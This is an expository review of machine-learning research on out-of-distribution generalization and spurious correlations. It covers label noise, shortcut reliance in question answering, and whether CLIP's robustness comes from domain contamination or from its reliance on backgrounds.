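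Strong spurious correlations would make this method overestimate accuracy. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that they bend both relations into curves, with the agreement curve above the accuracy curve, probably because models that use the same shortcut give the same wrong answers. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that label-free methods in general fail when the shifted groups combine class with a strongly correlated attribute, as in Waterbirds. The methods did not fail when the groups were the seven classes of an object-recognition dataset.

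### When better models do worse

The line relating in-distribution accuracy to OOD accuracy can also slope downward. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced a downward slope by adding wrong labels to data with a spurious correlation. In their version of Colored MNIST, the task was to tell digits below five from the rest. They trained networks until they fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and tested them on clean data with a weaker link between color and label. Networks with higher in-distribution accuracy did better OOD when there was little label noise, but worse when there was a lot.

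The same happened with more than 400 networks fine-tuned on satellite images in which region correlated with label. With 50% label noise, in-distribution and OOD accuracy were inversely related among networks that fit every training label. Without noise, the two rose together, so the spurious correlation alone was not enough to reverse the trend. They also rose together, though more weakly, when training on the noisy data stopped before the network had memorized it.

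A network can memorize wrong labels much as Puli and colleagues' linear model memorized its exceptions, by giving small weights to many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. These weights do little harm in-distribution, but if a shift moves many nuisance features against them, the small effects add up. Sanyal and colleagues prove a bound for a linear classifier. Suppose that it uses k nuisance features with weights between τ and M in size, and that the shift moves them independently, with spread σ and by a weighted average of γ against the weights. If every score the classifier gives the positive class is at most C, and C is below kτγ, the shift turns a correct positive prediction into a wrong one with probability at least

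1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²))

With invented values τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 1, this is 71% for 40 nuisance features and over 99.9% for 100.

More data can lower OOD accuracy because, at a fixed noise rate, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize. In the linear simulations, in-distribution accuracy rose with the amount of data while OOD accuracy fell. But the satellite experiment used an extreme noise rate of 50%, and the effect was strongest in models that had memorized all the noisy labels. It probably matters more for fine-tuning on a small, badly labeled dataset than for pretraining on a huge one.

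### Do OOD test sets expose shortcuts?

A test set can differ from the training data and still contain the same spurious correlation. If new photographs come from different cameras and countries but the gulls are still over water, a classifier that relies only on the water will be accurate. Relying more on the background could even raise a model's accuracy.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular OOD benchmarks don't reveal whether a model relies on spurious features. They derive conditions under which a shift does reveal this, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the datasets they audited still show it, which is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof that a model ignores spurious features. The benchmarks may still represent ordinary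 use, since a shortcut that works when a model moves from one real hospital to another may also work at the next.

Average accuracy on an OOD test set can also hide failures on part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched OOD test sets for subsets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. They trained classifiers to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from four sources and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across models, the correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy was 0.86 on the full test set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images. In a dataset of sketches, the largest such subset had only 250 of 3,929 images.

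A search for negative correlations tends to find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues tested each subset on models they had not used to select it. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was close to zero on the images that models most often got wrong. The reversal is therefore real, but its cause is less certain. For example, if the fifth source labels borderline X-rays differently, models that learned the original labels best would also do worse there, even if they used no shortcut.

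### A direct comparison in question answering

In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) measured shortcut reliance separately and compared it with OOD scores. They studied ten language models trained to find the answer to a question in a given passage, using SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The study covers five known shortcuts, such as choosing words close to those in the question, or the first person's name when the question begins with "who".

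For each shortcut, researchers split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it couldn't. They measured a model's reliance on the shortcut as the relative drop in its accuracy from the first group to the second. They then ranked the models by average reliance and by accuracy on each of five OOD datasets, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The researchers also trained a new model on each dataset and measured its reliance on the same shortcuts.

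| Dataset | Used as a test: τ with the shortcut ranking | Used for training: average drop without the shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Accuracy on three of the OOD sets tracked models' shortcut reliance slightly better than in-distribution accuracy did, and accuracy on two others tracked it much worse. The ranking of models by NaturalQuestions accuracy agreed with the ranking by shortcut reliance on barely more than half of the pairs. T5-Large ranked first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, although its average drop was 4.7%, compared with 3.6% for the model that relied least on shortcuts.

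The last column shows that models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA also relied on SQuAD's shortcuts, about five times as much as a SQuAD-trained model did. But shared shortcuts can't fully explain which test sets work, because TriviaQA was among the worst datasets for training and the best for testing. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions affects those scores, though they haven't tested this.

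The sample of ten models is also small, and several had similar scores. In-distribution accuracy has a built-in advantage because the reliance scores come from the same SQuAD questions. A counterfactual pair, two inputs that differ only in the suspected feature, tests for a shortcut more directly.

### How rankings depend on the shift

Researchers also use OOD accuracy to decide which training method is best, and the answer can depend on the dataset. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data, using over 100,000 models. They built 165 of the pairs from five datasets with labeled attributes. For example, in the training data for a shape-recognition task, color might correlate with shape, or one color might be rare or missing. Some pairs combined these shifts. The other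 three pairs came from iWildCam, fMoW and Camelyon17.

The table gives accuracy on those three for five of the 20 methods that started from ImageNet weights, with each method's rank among the 20.

| Method | iWildCam | fMoW | Camelyon17 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAugment (automatically chosen image distortions) | 70.2% (1st) | 50.1% (4th) | 90.6% (3rd) |
| Vision transformer, ordinary training | 69.8% (4th) | 51.7% (1st) | 91.3% (2nd) |
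| SagNet (trained to ignore image style) | 69.8% (3rd) | 49.3% (10th) | 81.1% (17th) |
| L2D (learned changes of image style) | 64.1% (14th) | 45.7% (15th) | 94.9% (1st) |
| IRM | 57.4% (19th) | 30.9% (20th) | 85.5% (11th) |

Across all 20 methods, τ for these accuracies is 0.57 between iWildCam and fMoW, 0.27 between fMoW and Camelyon17, and 0.07 between iWildCam and Camelyon17. Some of the reordering reflects tiny differences in accuracy, since the top 12 methods on fMoW are within about three points of each other. L2D's change in rank reflects larger differences. It beat every other method on Camelyon17 by more than three points and trailed the best method by six points on each of the other datasets.

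Jeon and colleagues emphasize that a method that helps with one type of shift tends to help with others. For example, AutoAugment and the vision transformer ranked near the top on all three datasets. In the paper's controlled data, spurious correlations were the hardest type of shift, and combining them with rare or missing attribute values barely reduced accuracy further.

For a model used zero-shot, accuracy depends on the prompt as well as the shift. LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 vision-language model, scored 49.0% on the simple shapes in one dataset with a general instruction to classify the image, and 86.4% with a prompt written for that dataset.

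## Does CLIP generalize to new kinds of image, or has it seen them all?

CLIP's most striking early results were on images that aren't photographs. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions of 200 of them. The table gives the accuracies Radford and colleagues reported for zero-shot CLIP and two of the strongest earlier classifiers.

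| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 88.3% | 47.6% | 74.7% |
| ResNeXt-101, pretrained on Instagram images | 86.4% | 59.1% | 80.0% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2% | 60.2% | 88.9% |

CLIP was 12 points worse than EfficientNet on ImageNet's photographs and 13 points better on sketches. CLIP models narrowed the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven shifted test sets by up to 75%.

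However, the Instagram model, which was also trained on a large web collection, almost matched CLIP on sketches. Radford and colleagues themselves thought that CLIP's gain on ImageNet-R probably came from "significant amounts of creative content" in its training data. If so, CLIP's high scores on drawings reflect domain contamination.

### Data, captions or loss?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways that could explain its robustness. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues ruled out training set size, then tested the other possible causes one at a time.

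To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, the researchers needed the same images with and without text. Many ImageNet photographs come from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They then trained one model on the images and text with CLIP's method, and another on the same images with class labels. On most distribution shifts, both models followed the same accuracy trend, well below that of OpenAI's CLIP. The caption-trained model got 31.5% on ImageNet and only 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. Starting from the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

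They also tested a different training method on 15 million captioned Flickr images, a dataset on which CLIP training does produce robustness. They first pretrained an encoder on the images alone, teaching it to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This model reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the full captions.

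Prompts and the loss function didn't explain CLIP's robustness either. In over a hundred experiments with different prompts, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, and the rise was no larger than it would be if the model gave random answers for some of the images. Models pretrained on ImageNet with similar contrastive losses showed little or no effective robustness.

This leaves the training distribution as the explanation, but doesn't show which property of it helps. A model trained on a wide variety of photographs may learn features that carry over to drawings, or its training set may simply contain drawings.

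### Removing the closest matches

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M for the images most similar to each test image. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images used to reproduce CLIP. About 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates, but only 35% of those with no similar counterpart.

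They therefore removed the similar images and retrained. Let s(t, x) be the similarity of a test image t and a training image x, measured by the cosine between their vectors in a CLIP image encoder. For every test image t, they deleted each LAION image x for which

s(t, x) > max over z in ImageNet's training set of s(t, z)

After LAION was pruned, no test sketch had a closer match there than among ImageNet's own photographs. The baseline training set combined about 200 million deduplicated LAION images with ImageNet's training set. Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch removed 8.3 million images and lowered accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. Pruning for ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million and lowered accuracy on that test set from 72.9% to 69.5%. A model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs but trained only on ImageNet would be expected to get roughly 14% on the sketches.

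Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's performance and that the scale and diversity of its data must have taught it more general features. They also acknowledged that their pruning did not remove whole styles. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, they removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of other animals and objects in the training set. Removing a whole style would require a classifier that could recognize it, and they doubted that anyone could define a style precisely enough.

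### Training on photographs alone

A year later, an overlapping team built that classifier in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They used texture to sort images into natural images, renditions and an ambiguous group. An image that keeps fine-grained texture is natural, even if it is grainy or has a watermark, and one with flat or simplified texture is a rendition. A tattoo on a clearly visible hand is ambiguous. One annotator labeled 19,000 LAION images by this rule, and when two others relabeled 3,000 of them, the majority agreed with the original labels 93% of the time.

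The researchers trained several domain classifiers on 13,000 of these images and chose the best one for each domain. They set the thresholds so that 98% of the validation images that a classifier accepted belonged to its domain. With these strict thresholds, the natural-image classifier accepted only 41% of the natural images in the validation set, and the rendition classifier accepted only 35% of the renditions. But LAION is so large that they still got 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition) from the 200 million images. The remaining 64% went into neither dataset.

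The test sets needed cleaning too, since they included some photographs among the renditions. Filtering with the same classifiers reduced ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to 15,847 and ImageNet-Sketch from 50,889 to 34,564. The same classifiers were also used to clean DomainNet, which contains photographs, paintings, clipart and other styles of image in 345 classes.

The team then trained CLIP models from scratch on equally large datasets. The table shows average accuracy on five cleaned test sets of natural images and seven of renditions.

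| Training set (57 million images) | Natural images | Renditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in its training data, the model lost more than half its accuracy on them but was slightly better on natural images, so it wasn't worse in general. The lack of ambiguous images in LAION-Natural doesn't explain its gap with the random sample, because the two mixed datasets lack them too, and models trained on those still score above 40% on renditions.

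This result overturns the 2023 interpretation because the earlier pruning had left most of the drawings in the training set. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their new classifiers on the training set pruned for all the test sets together, they found that at least 6.4% of it, or more than 11 million images, were renditions. The earlier experiment had therefore shown only that CLIP doesn't need a near-copy of the test image. The later one shows that CLIP does much worse without drawings, so its high scores on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R were largely due to domain contamination.

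The 17.8% accuracy is still far above chance on test sets with 200 or more classes, which suggests some generalization to renditions. The figure may be a slight overestimate, because the classifier probably missed some drawings. Adding natural images to the training set also reduced the number of renditions the model needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. On shifts between kinds of photograph, such as objects seen from odd angles, the model trained on LAION-Natural kept all of CLIP's effective robustness. It is still unclear whether this is real generalization, because LAION may well contain plenty of oddly angled photographs.

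The largest training set in these experiments had 57 million images, a seventh of what OpenAI used for CLIP, and all the models used the same fairly small image encoder. The ratio between the accuracies of the natural-image model and the random-sample model hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million images. This is decent evidence that more photographs alone wouldn't close the gap, though it requires extrapolating to larger training sets. The team also didn't test other domains, such as medical scans or satellite images, or check that LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition contain the same objects in similar proportions. If drawings on the web show certain objects unusually often, some of the benefit of adding them could come from the objects rather than the style.

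### Four training mixtures

Suppose a model has trained on photographs of lions and on sketches of many other things, but no sketches of lions. Recognizing a sketch of a lion would require compositional generalization, the ability to handle a new combination of a familiar class and style. If the training data had contained no sketches at all, the same task would require domain generalization. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by controlling which classes and styles went into the training data.

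In their main experiments, they trained models on the captioned ImageNet photographs described above and photographs from DomainNet, plus various combinations of DomainNet's five other styles: sketches, clipart, paintings, infographics and very crude "quickdraw" doodles. They held out 15 of the 345 classes, including lion, banana and traffic light, and tested each model on images of those classes in one style, with all 345 classes as possible answers. The first four rows of the table show the four mixtures. The last row adds training images of the tested classes in the tested style, as an estimate of the best achievable accuracy.

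| Added to the photographs | Sketch | Clipart | Painting | Infographic | Quickdraw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 19.5% | 20.3% | 34.1% | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| The four other styles, all classes | 30.1% | 27.4% | 33.8% | 13.6% | 4.8% |
| The tested style, 330 other classes | 19.2% | 17.1% | 31.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| Both of these | 28.1% | 27.6% | 34.6% | 12.7% | 1.7% |
| Both, plus the 15 tested classes in the tested style | 44.3% | 36.6% | 41.8% | 18.8% | 51.5% |

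Training on other styles raised a model's accuracy on sketches by more than ten points, even though it had never trained on a sketch. So CLIP can generalize to a new domain to some extent, if its training data is varied enough. In Kempf and colleagues' results, diversity helped a lot with sketches and clipart, a little with infographics, and not at all with paintings, so their claim that domain diversity is essential is too broad. When they added the styles one by one, clipart and paintings helped most with sketches, while infographics and doodles did little or slightly lowered accuracy. Having a training style that resembles the test style seems to matter more than the number of styles.

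Adding sketches of the 330 other classes didn't improve accuracy on sketches of the 15 held-out classes. With the other styles present, accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. That drop is not much larger than the variation between training runs, but one would have expected a clear gain.

Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was using sketch style as a shortcut. Every sketch in this training data shows one of the 330 classes and never a lion, so sketch style is evidence against "lion". A model that relies on this spurious feature will assign a sketched lion to one of the classes that appeared as sketches in training. To test this, they replaced the sketches with others from ImageNet-Sketch that showed only objects outside the 345 possible answers. Accuracy on the held-out classes rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, or from 19.2% to 27.1% without the other styles. The replacement also changed which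 objects, and how many, appeared as sketches, so the test isn't perfectly clean. But when they kept the new sketches and gradually removed the original ones, accuracy rose fairly steadily, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

This could reconcile the two LAION experiments. The pruned 2023 training set still contained millions of drawings, along with photographs of nearly everything, which is roughly the situation in which compositional generalization works. CLIP may have recognized a sketched dog by combining what it learned from photographs of dogs and sketches of other things. Kempf and colleagues propose this explanation and say it needs more analysis. Some sketches of dogs may also have survived the pruning, since the procedure removed only those closer to a test image than any ImageNet photograph was.

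The main trends held with other encoders and with a different loss function, but weakened with more data. A model trained on a base of roughly 10 million captioned web images, with no added styles, reached 48.3% on sketches, and adding the four other styles raised this only to 51.2%. Domain contamination is again the likely reason, because this base dataset already contains many sketches and clipart images.

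Kempf and colleagues' results on captions partly conflict with those of Fang and colleagues. They also trained ordinary classifiers on their mixtures. Like CLIP, these became more robust as the styles grew more varied, but CLIP was consistently better, possibly because captions carry more information than class labels. The data still looks like the main cause, but the claim that language contributes nothing of its own is less secure.

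### Why the doodles fail

Quickdraw is the outlier in the table. When its training data included doodles of the 330 other classes, the model correctly classified 50.7% of doodles of those classes but only 1.7% of doodles of the 15 held-out classes. Learning to recognize doodles of some objects did not help it recognize doodles of new ones.

Kempf and colleagues first tested whether the captions caused the low accuracy. Half of the captions for the DomainNet images named the style ("a doodle of a lion"), and a model can reduce its loss on such captions by grouping all doodles together, away from other pictures of the same objects. The model's output vectors for doodles did form a separate cluster. When Kempf and colleagues retrained the model with captions that never mentioned the style, the doodles' vectors lay among those of the other images, but accuracy on the held-out classes was even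 lower, at 0.7%.

So the explanation had to lie earlier in the network. The researchers compared each layer's activations for images of the same class in different styles. They also traced circuits, meaning the neurons with the largest effect on the model's answer and the earlier neurons with the largest effect on those. Doodles produced less similar activations than the other styles, and their circuits shared fewer neurons with those for other styles. On a measure that also accounts for the connections between neurons, circuit similarity was 0.218 for doodles and 0.268 for the other styles.

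On their account, the network processes doodles largely in separate circuits. These work for the 330 classes they were trained on, but can't use what the network learned about lions from photographs and paintings, because that knowledge is in a different circuit. When styles share intermediate features, the network can use what it learned about a class in one style to recognize it in the others. Consistent with this, the output vectors of models trained on varied styles shared more features between styles, by about 7 percentage points for clipart and 4 for sketches.

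The account is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. The difference in circuit similarity is modest and comes from a single style that failed. A stronger test would force the network to use the same circuits for doodles and other images, then check whether accuracy on the held-out doodles improves.

### Newer encoders and stranger images

More recent encoders do much better on drawings. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces a 7-billion-parameter encoder trained only on images, and compares it with other encoders by training a linear probe on each one using ImageNet's photographs.

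| Encoder | Learns from | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | Images | 81.1% | 65.4% |
| DINOv3 | Images | 91.1% | 71.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and captions | 92.2% | 71.8% |

An encoder trained without any text now scores within about a point of one of the best image-text encoders, which fits the view that captions are not the main source of robustness. The comparison can't show that either model generalizes to unseen styles, because the encoders' training data may have included drawings, even though the probe is trained only on photographs.

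Retraining such large models on photographs alone would take a great deal of compute. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) uses less by applying an unlearning method to make an already trained CLIP forget certain domains. This approximates a model that was never trained on them, though the forgetting may be incomplete. The paper also warns against forcing a pretrained model to ignore style altogether, since this could destroy useful features it learned from varied data.

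Another way to test generalization is to create kinds of image that hardly exist on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C, the standard test of distorted photographs, no longer measures OOD generalization for web-trained models, because the web is full of blurred and badly compressed pictures. They designed six stranger distortions. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other small pictures, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with overlapping shapes. The new images were much further from LAION than ImageNet-C was (about 70 against 40 on a standard measure of the distance between image collections).

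Li and colleagues had 58 models and 19 people sort the distorted images into 16 broad classes such as bird, boat and chair. Most models did far worse on these images than on ImageNet-C, and their scores varied widely, but the best models matched or beat the best human participants. This is evidence against the view that large vision models succeed only on kinds of image they were trained on. However, the shift differs from the one in the LAION-Natural experiment, because distorted photographs keep some of the original colors or textures, which line drawings lack.

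## Does CLIP recognize objects by their backgrounds?

A photograph of a polar bear on grass tests whether CLIP uses the background as a shortcut more directly than a sketch or distorted image does, because only the surroundings are changed. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, collected such photographs in a dataset called CounterAnimal. They concluded that CLIP models learn spurious links between animals and backgrounds, and that these links hardly affect ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Researchers in two later studies dispute how much of the effect comes from the background.

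### The CounterAnimal photographs

The photographs come from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations. Wang and colleagues downloaded several hundred for each of many animals that are ImageNet classes, removed unclear ones, and labeled the rest by background, such as snow, grass, water or sky. They had a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M classify the photographs, with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as possible answers. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy on it varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. The photographs with that animal's highest-accuracy background became the "easy" group, and those with its lowest-accuracy background became the "hard" group.

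The final dataset has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 animals. The model used for sorting recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. It recognized 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% of those in trees.

In the table, ViT stands for vision transformer. The letter gives the model's size (B is smaller than L), and the number is the width in pixels of the patches the model cuts each image into.

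| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used for sorting) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B (strictly filtered) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| Classifier, ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
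| Classifier, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| Classifier, ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Every CLIP model did worse on the hard photographs. Larger models and filtered training data reduced the drop, but more data alone barely did. For a ViT-B/16, switching from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, which is five times larger, reduced the drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points.

The difference between CLIP and ImageNet classifiers looks smaller when the models compared have similar accuracy on the easy photographs, as in effective robustness. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and the ImageNet ViT-B/16 are within half a point of each other on the easy group, and the CLIP model is 4.7 points worse on the hard group. The difference between the DataComp model and ConvNeXt-L is only 1.6 points.

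Wang and colleagues also argue that CLIP's training objective does not protect against spurious features. They prove this for a simplified CLIP with linear encoders and two features, one for the animal and one for the background. In this setup, the animal feature has an average strength of 1 and variance σ², and the background almost always agrees with the label in training. If the background feature's strength is at least 1 + σ²/2, the model misclassifies about half or more of the examples whose background points to the other class. They also fine-tuned real CLIP models on pictures of nine kinds of objects, in which the background color usually indicated the class. Models fine-tuned with CLIP's loss were no more robust than those fine-tuned the ordinary way, even when the captions named the background color.

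The way CounterAnimal's photographs were chosen weakens the comparison with ImageNet classifiers. Wang and colleagues describe the easy backgrounds as common and the hard ones as less common, but they sorted them by one CLIP model's accuracy, not by how often they appear in its training data. Other CLIP models are likely to share that model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues object that earlier robustness tests targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet models and so made CLIP look better than it is. CounterAnimal may make ImageNet models look better than they are, because it targets the weaknesses of CLIP. It shows that the two kinds of model have different weaknesses, but not that CLIP's are worse overall.

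### Masking the background

If the background causes the drop, removing it should close the gap between the groups. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues tested this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025). They used a segmentation model to outline the separate objects in a picture, turned everything outside an object's outline gray, then cropped the picture around the object and enlarged it.

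For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, masking reduced the gap from 15.0 to 8.5 points. They chose the outlined object that gave the correct label the highest probability, which requires knowing that label. A method that didn't use the label gave almost the same gap, 8.8 points. The masking itself seems to work, since it raised the same model's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 83.6% to 96.0%.

Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that backgrounds are a factor but may not be the main reason the hard photographs are hard. For this model, masking removed a substantial 43% of the gap, although some of that may come from enlarging the animals. They also tested AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the object's outline as an extra input, and its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence, because AlphaCLIP still receives the background. Two CLIP models trained on filtered data provide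 stronger evidence. Their gaps stayed at around 10 and 6 points with or without the background, so the background seems to explain almost none of the gap for those models.

### Which part of the image caused the error?

The animals themselves may look different in the two groups. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, point out that the easy and hard flamingos are in different poses, as expected when one group stands in water and the other is seen against the sky. An arctic fox on grass often has its brown summer coat, while one on snow is usually white. Masking the background does not remove these differences.

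Agarwal and colleagues therefore developed a way to estimate which part of an image is responsible for CLIP's answer. They group the image's patches into clusters with similar vectors, so that one cluster might cover the water and another the bird. They then block one cluster at a time, so that the encoder can't use its patches at any layer, and measure how far the image's similarity to the label falls. If s is the original similarity and sₖ the similarity with cluster k blocked, the cluster's importance is

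wₖ = (s − sₖ) / Σⱼ (s − sⱼ)

Suppose that a photograph of a water ouzel, a bird that feeds in streams, has a similarity of 0.30 to its correct label. Blocking the water lowers this to 0.22, blocking the bird lowers it to 0.28, and blocking anything else has no effect. The water accounts for 80% of the total drop, so its importance is 0.8 and the bird's is 0.2. CLIP labels the photograph correctly, but mostly because of the water, and measuring accuracy can't reveal this. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Agarwal and colleagues found a real case with a water ouzel.

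To classify errors, they computed the importance map for the wrong label CLIP chose and checked whether it overlapped more with the animal or the background. If the map overlapped more with the animal, GPT-4o judged whether the chosen class looked similar to the correct one. On CounterAnimal, a CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background accounted for only 6.2% of errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group. About 60% of all errors were confusions between similar-looking classes, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

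Background-driven errors rose from 2.0% to 3.4% of all photographs, which accounts for only about a tenth of the gap between the groups. Masking removed 43% of the gap for a different CLIP model. The two results probably differ partly because a background can change which of two similar species the model picks, even when most of the evidence comes from the animal. If a spotted cat looks almost equally like a jaguar and a cheetah, a little grass could determine the model's answer. The importance map would still highlight the cat, and the error would count as a confusion between similar classes, so the estimate of a tenth probably understates the background's role.

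### Changing one thing at a time

For a more controlled test, Agarwal and colleagues created COVAR, a dataset of edited images. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including zebras, submarines and studio couches, and used an image-editing model to put each object in 20 new settings, which gave 33,000 images. They then made 11 more versions of each image by changing the object's size, the viewpoint, the orientation or the framing, for a total of 396,000.

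New backgrounds lowered the accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/16 by an average of 23.8 points compared with the original pictures. The drop ranged from little or nothing for three classes to more than 50 points for three others. The table gives results for seven of the 18 models tested. "Small object" means the picture was also extended outward so that the object filled less of it.

| Model and training data | Accuracy, new background | Accuracy, small object | Background-driven errors, new background | Background-driven errors, small object |
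| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9% | 22.1% | 14.0% | 38.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2% | 25.0% | 15.6% | 33.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7% | 30.1% | 16.9% | 35.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 32.6% | 15.7% | 30.2% |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6% | 33.5% | 17.8% | 32.7% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, DFN-5B (filtered) | 65.2% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 30.4% |
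| SigLIP 2 SO/14, WebLI | 63.3% | 36.9% | 25.3% | 42.3% |

The last two columns are shares of each model's errors, not of all images. With new backgrounds, the share of background-driven errors is at least twice the roughly 7% that Agarwal and colleagues found on CounterAnimal, and for most models it about doubles again when the object is small. In one example, CLIP recognized an elephant on a railway track but called it a freight car when it took up less of the picture. Relying on the surroundings is partly reasonable here, since a tiny object offers little detail. Changing the viewpoint also lowered accuracy sharply, to 26.1% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, but the share of background-driven errors barely changed, so the drop in accuracy seems to reflect a general difficulty with unusual views.

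Agarwal and colleagues recommend filtered training data and smaller patches, but the evidence for both is mixed. The DataComp ViT-L/14 has a slightly lower share of background-driven errors than its LAION-2B counterpart, but the difference on new backgrounds is only 1.2 points. With smaller patches, the share fell from 23.6% to 14.2% in the DataComp ViT-B models but was slightly higher in OpenAI's. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but the share driven by the background did not fall. SigLIP 2, one of the newest encoders in the comparison, was among the most accurate but had a higher share of background-driven errors than most of the CLIP models.

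### Looking inside the image vector

Choosing a background to test presupposes that someone already suspects backgrounds. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched for misleading features without naming them in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal vector x as a sum of a few components out of a large set:

x ≈ Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ + constant

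Each vⱼ is a fixed direction, and aⱼ is how strongly that direction is active in a given image. The trained autoencoders have 30,000 components, of which at most 64 are active at once. The images that most strongly activate a component suggest what it represents, such as clip art or a car logo.

Next, they estimated how much each component contributes to the similarity y between an image and a label. The contribution Rⱼ is the amount by which y would fall if aⱼ were zero, and it is approximately

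Rⱼ ≈ aⱼ × ∂y/∂aⱼ

A simpler method ranks components only by how closely vⱼ points toward the label's vector. It doesn't account for how active the component is or whether the rest of the image already supplies the same information. Dreyer and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked components under each method, and the similarity fell further with their ranking.

To find failures, they recorded each component's usual contribution on images of a class. They then looked at images of other things that scored highly for that class's label, and flagged any component whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its usual level. After checking the flagged components by hand, they reported over 220 failure cases of four kinds.

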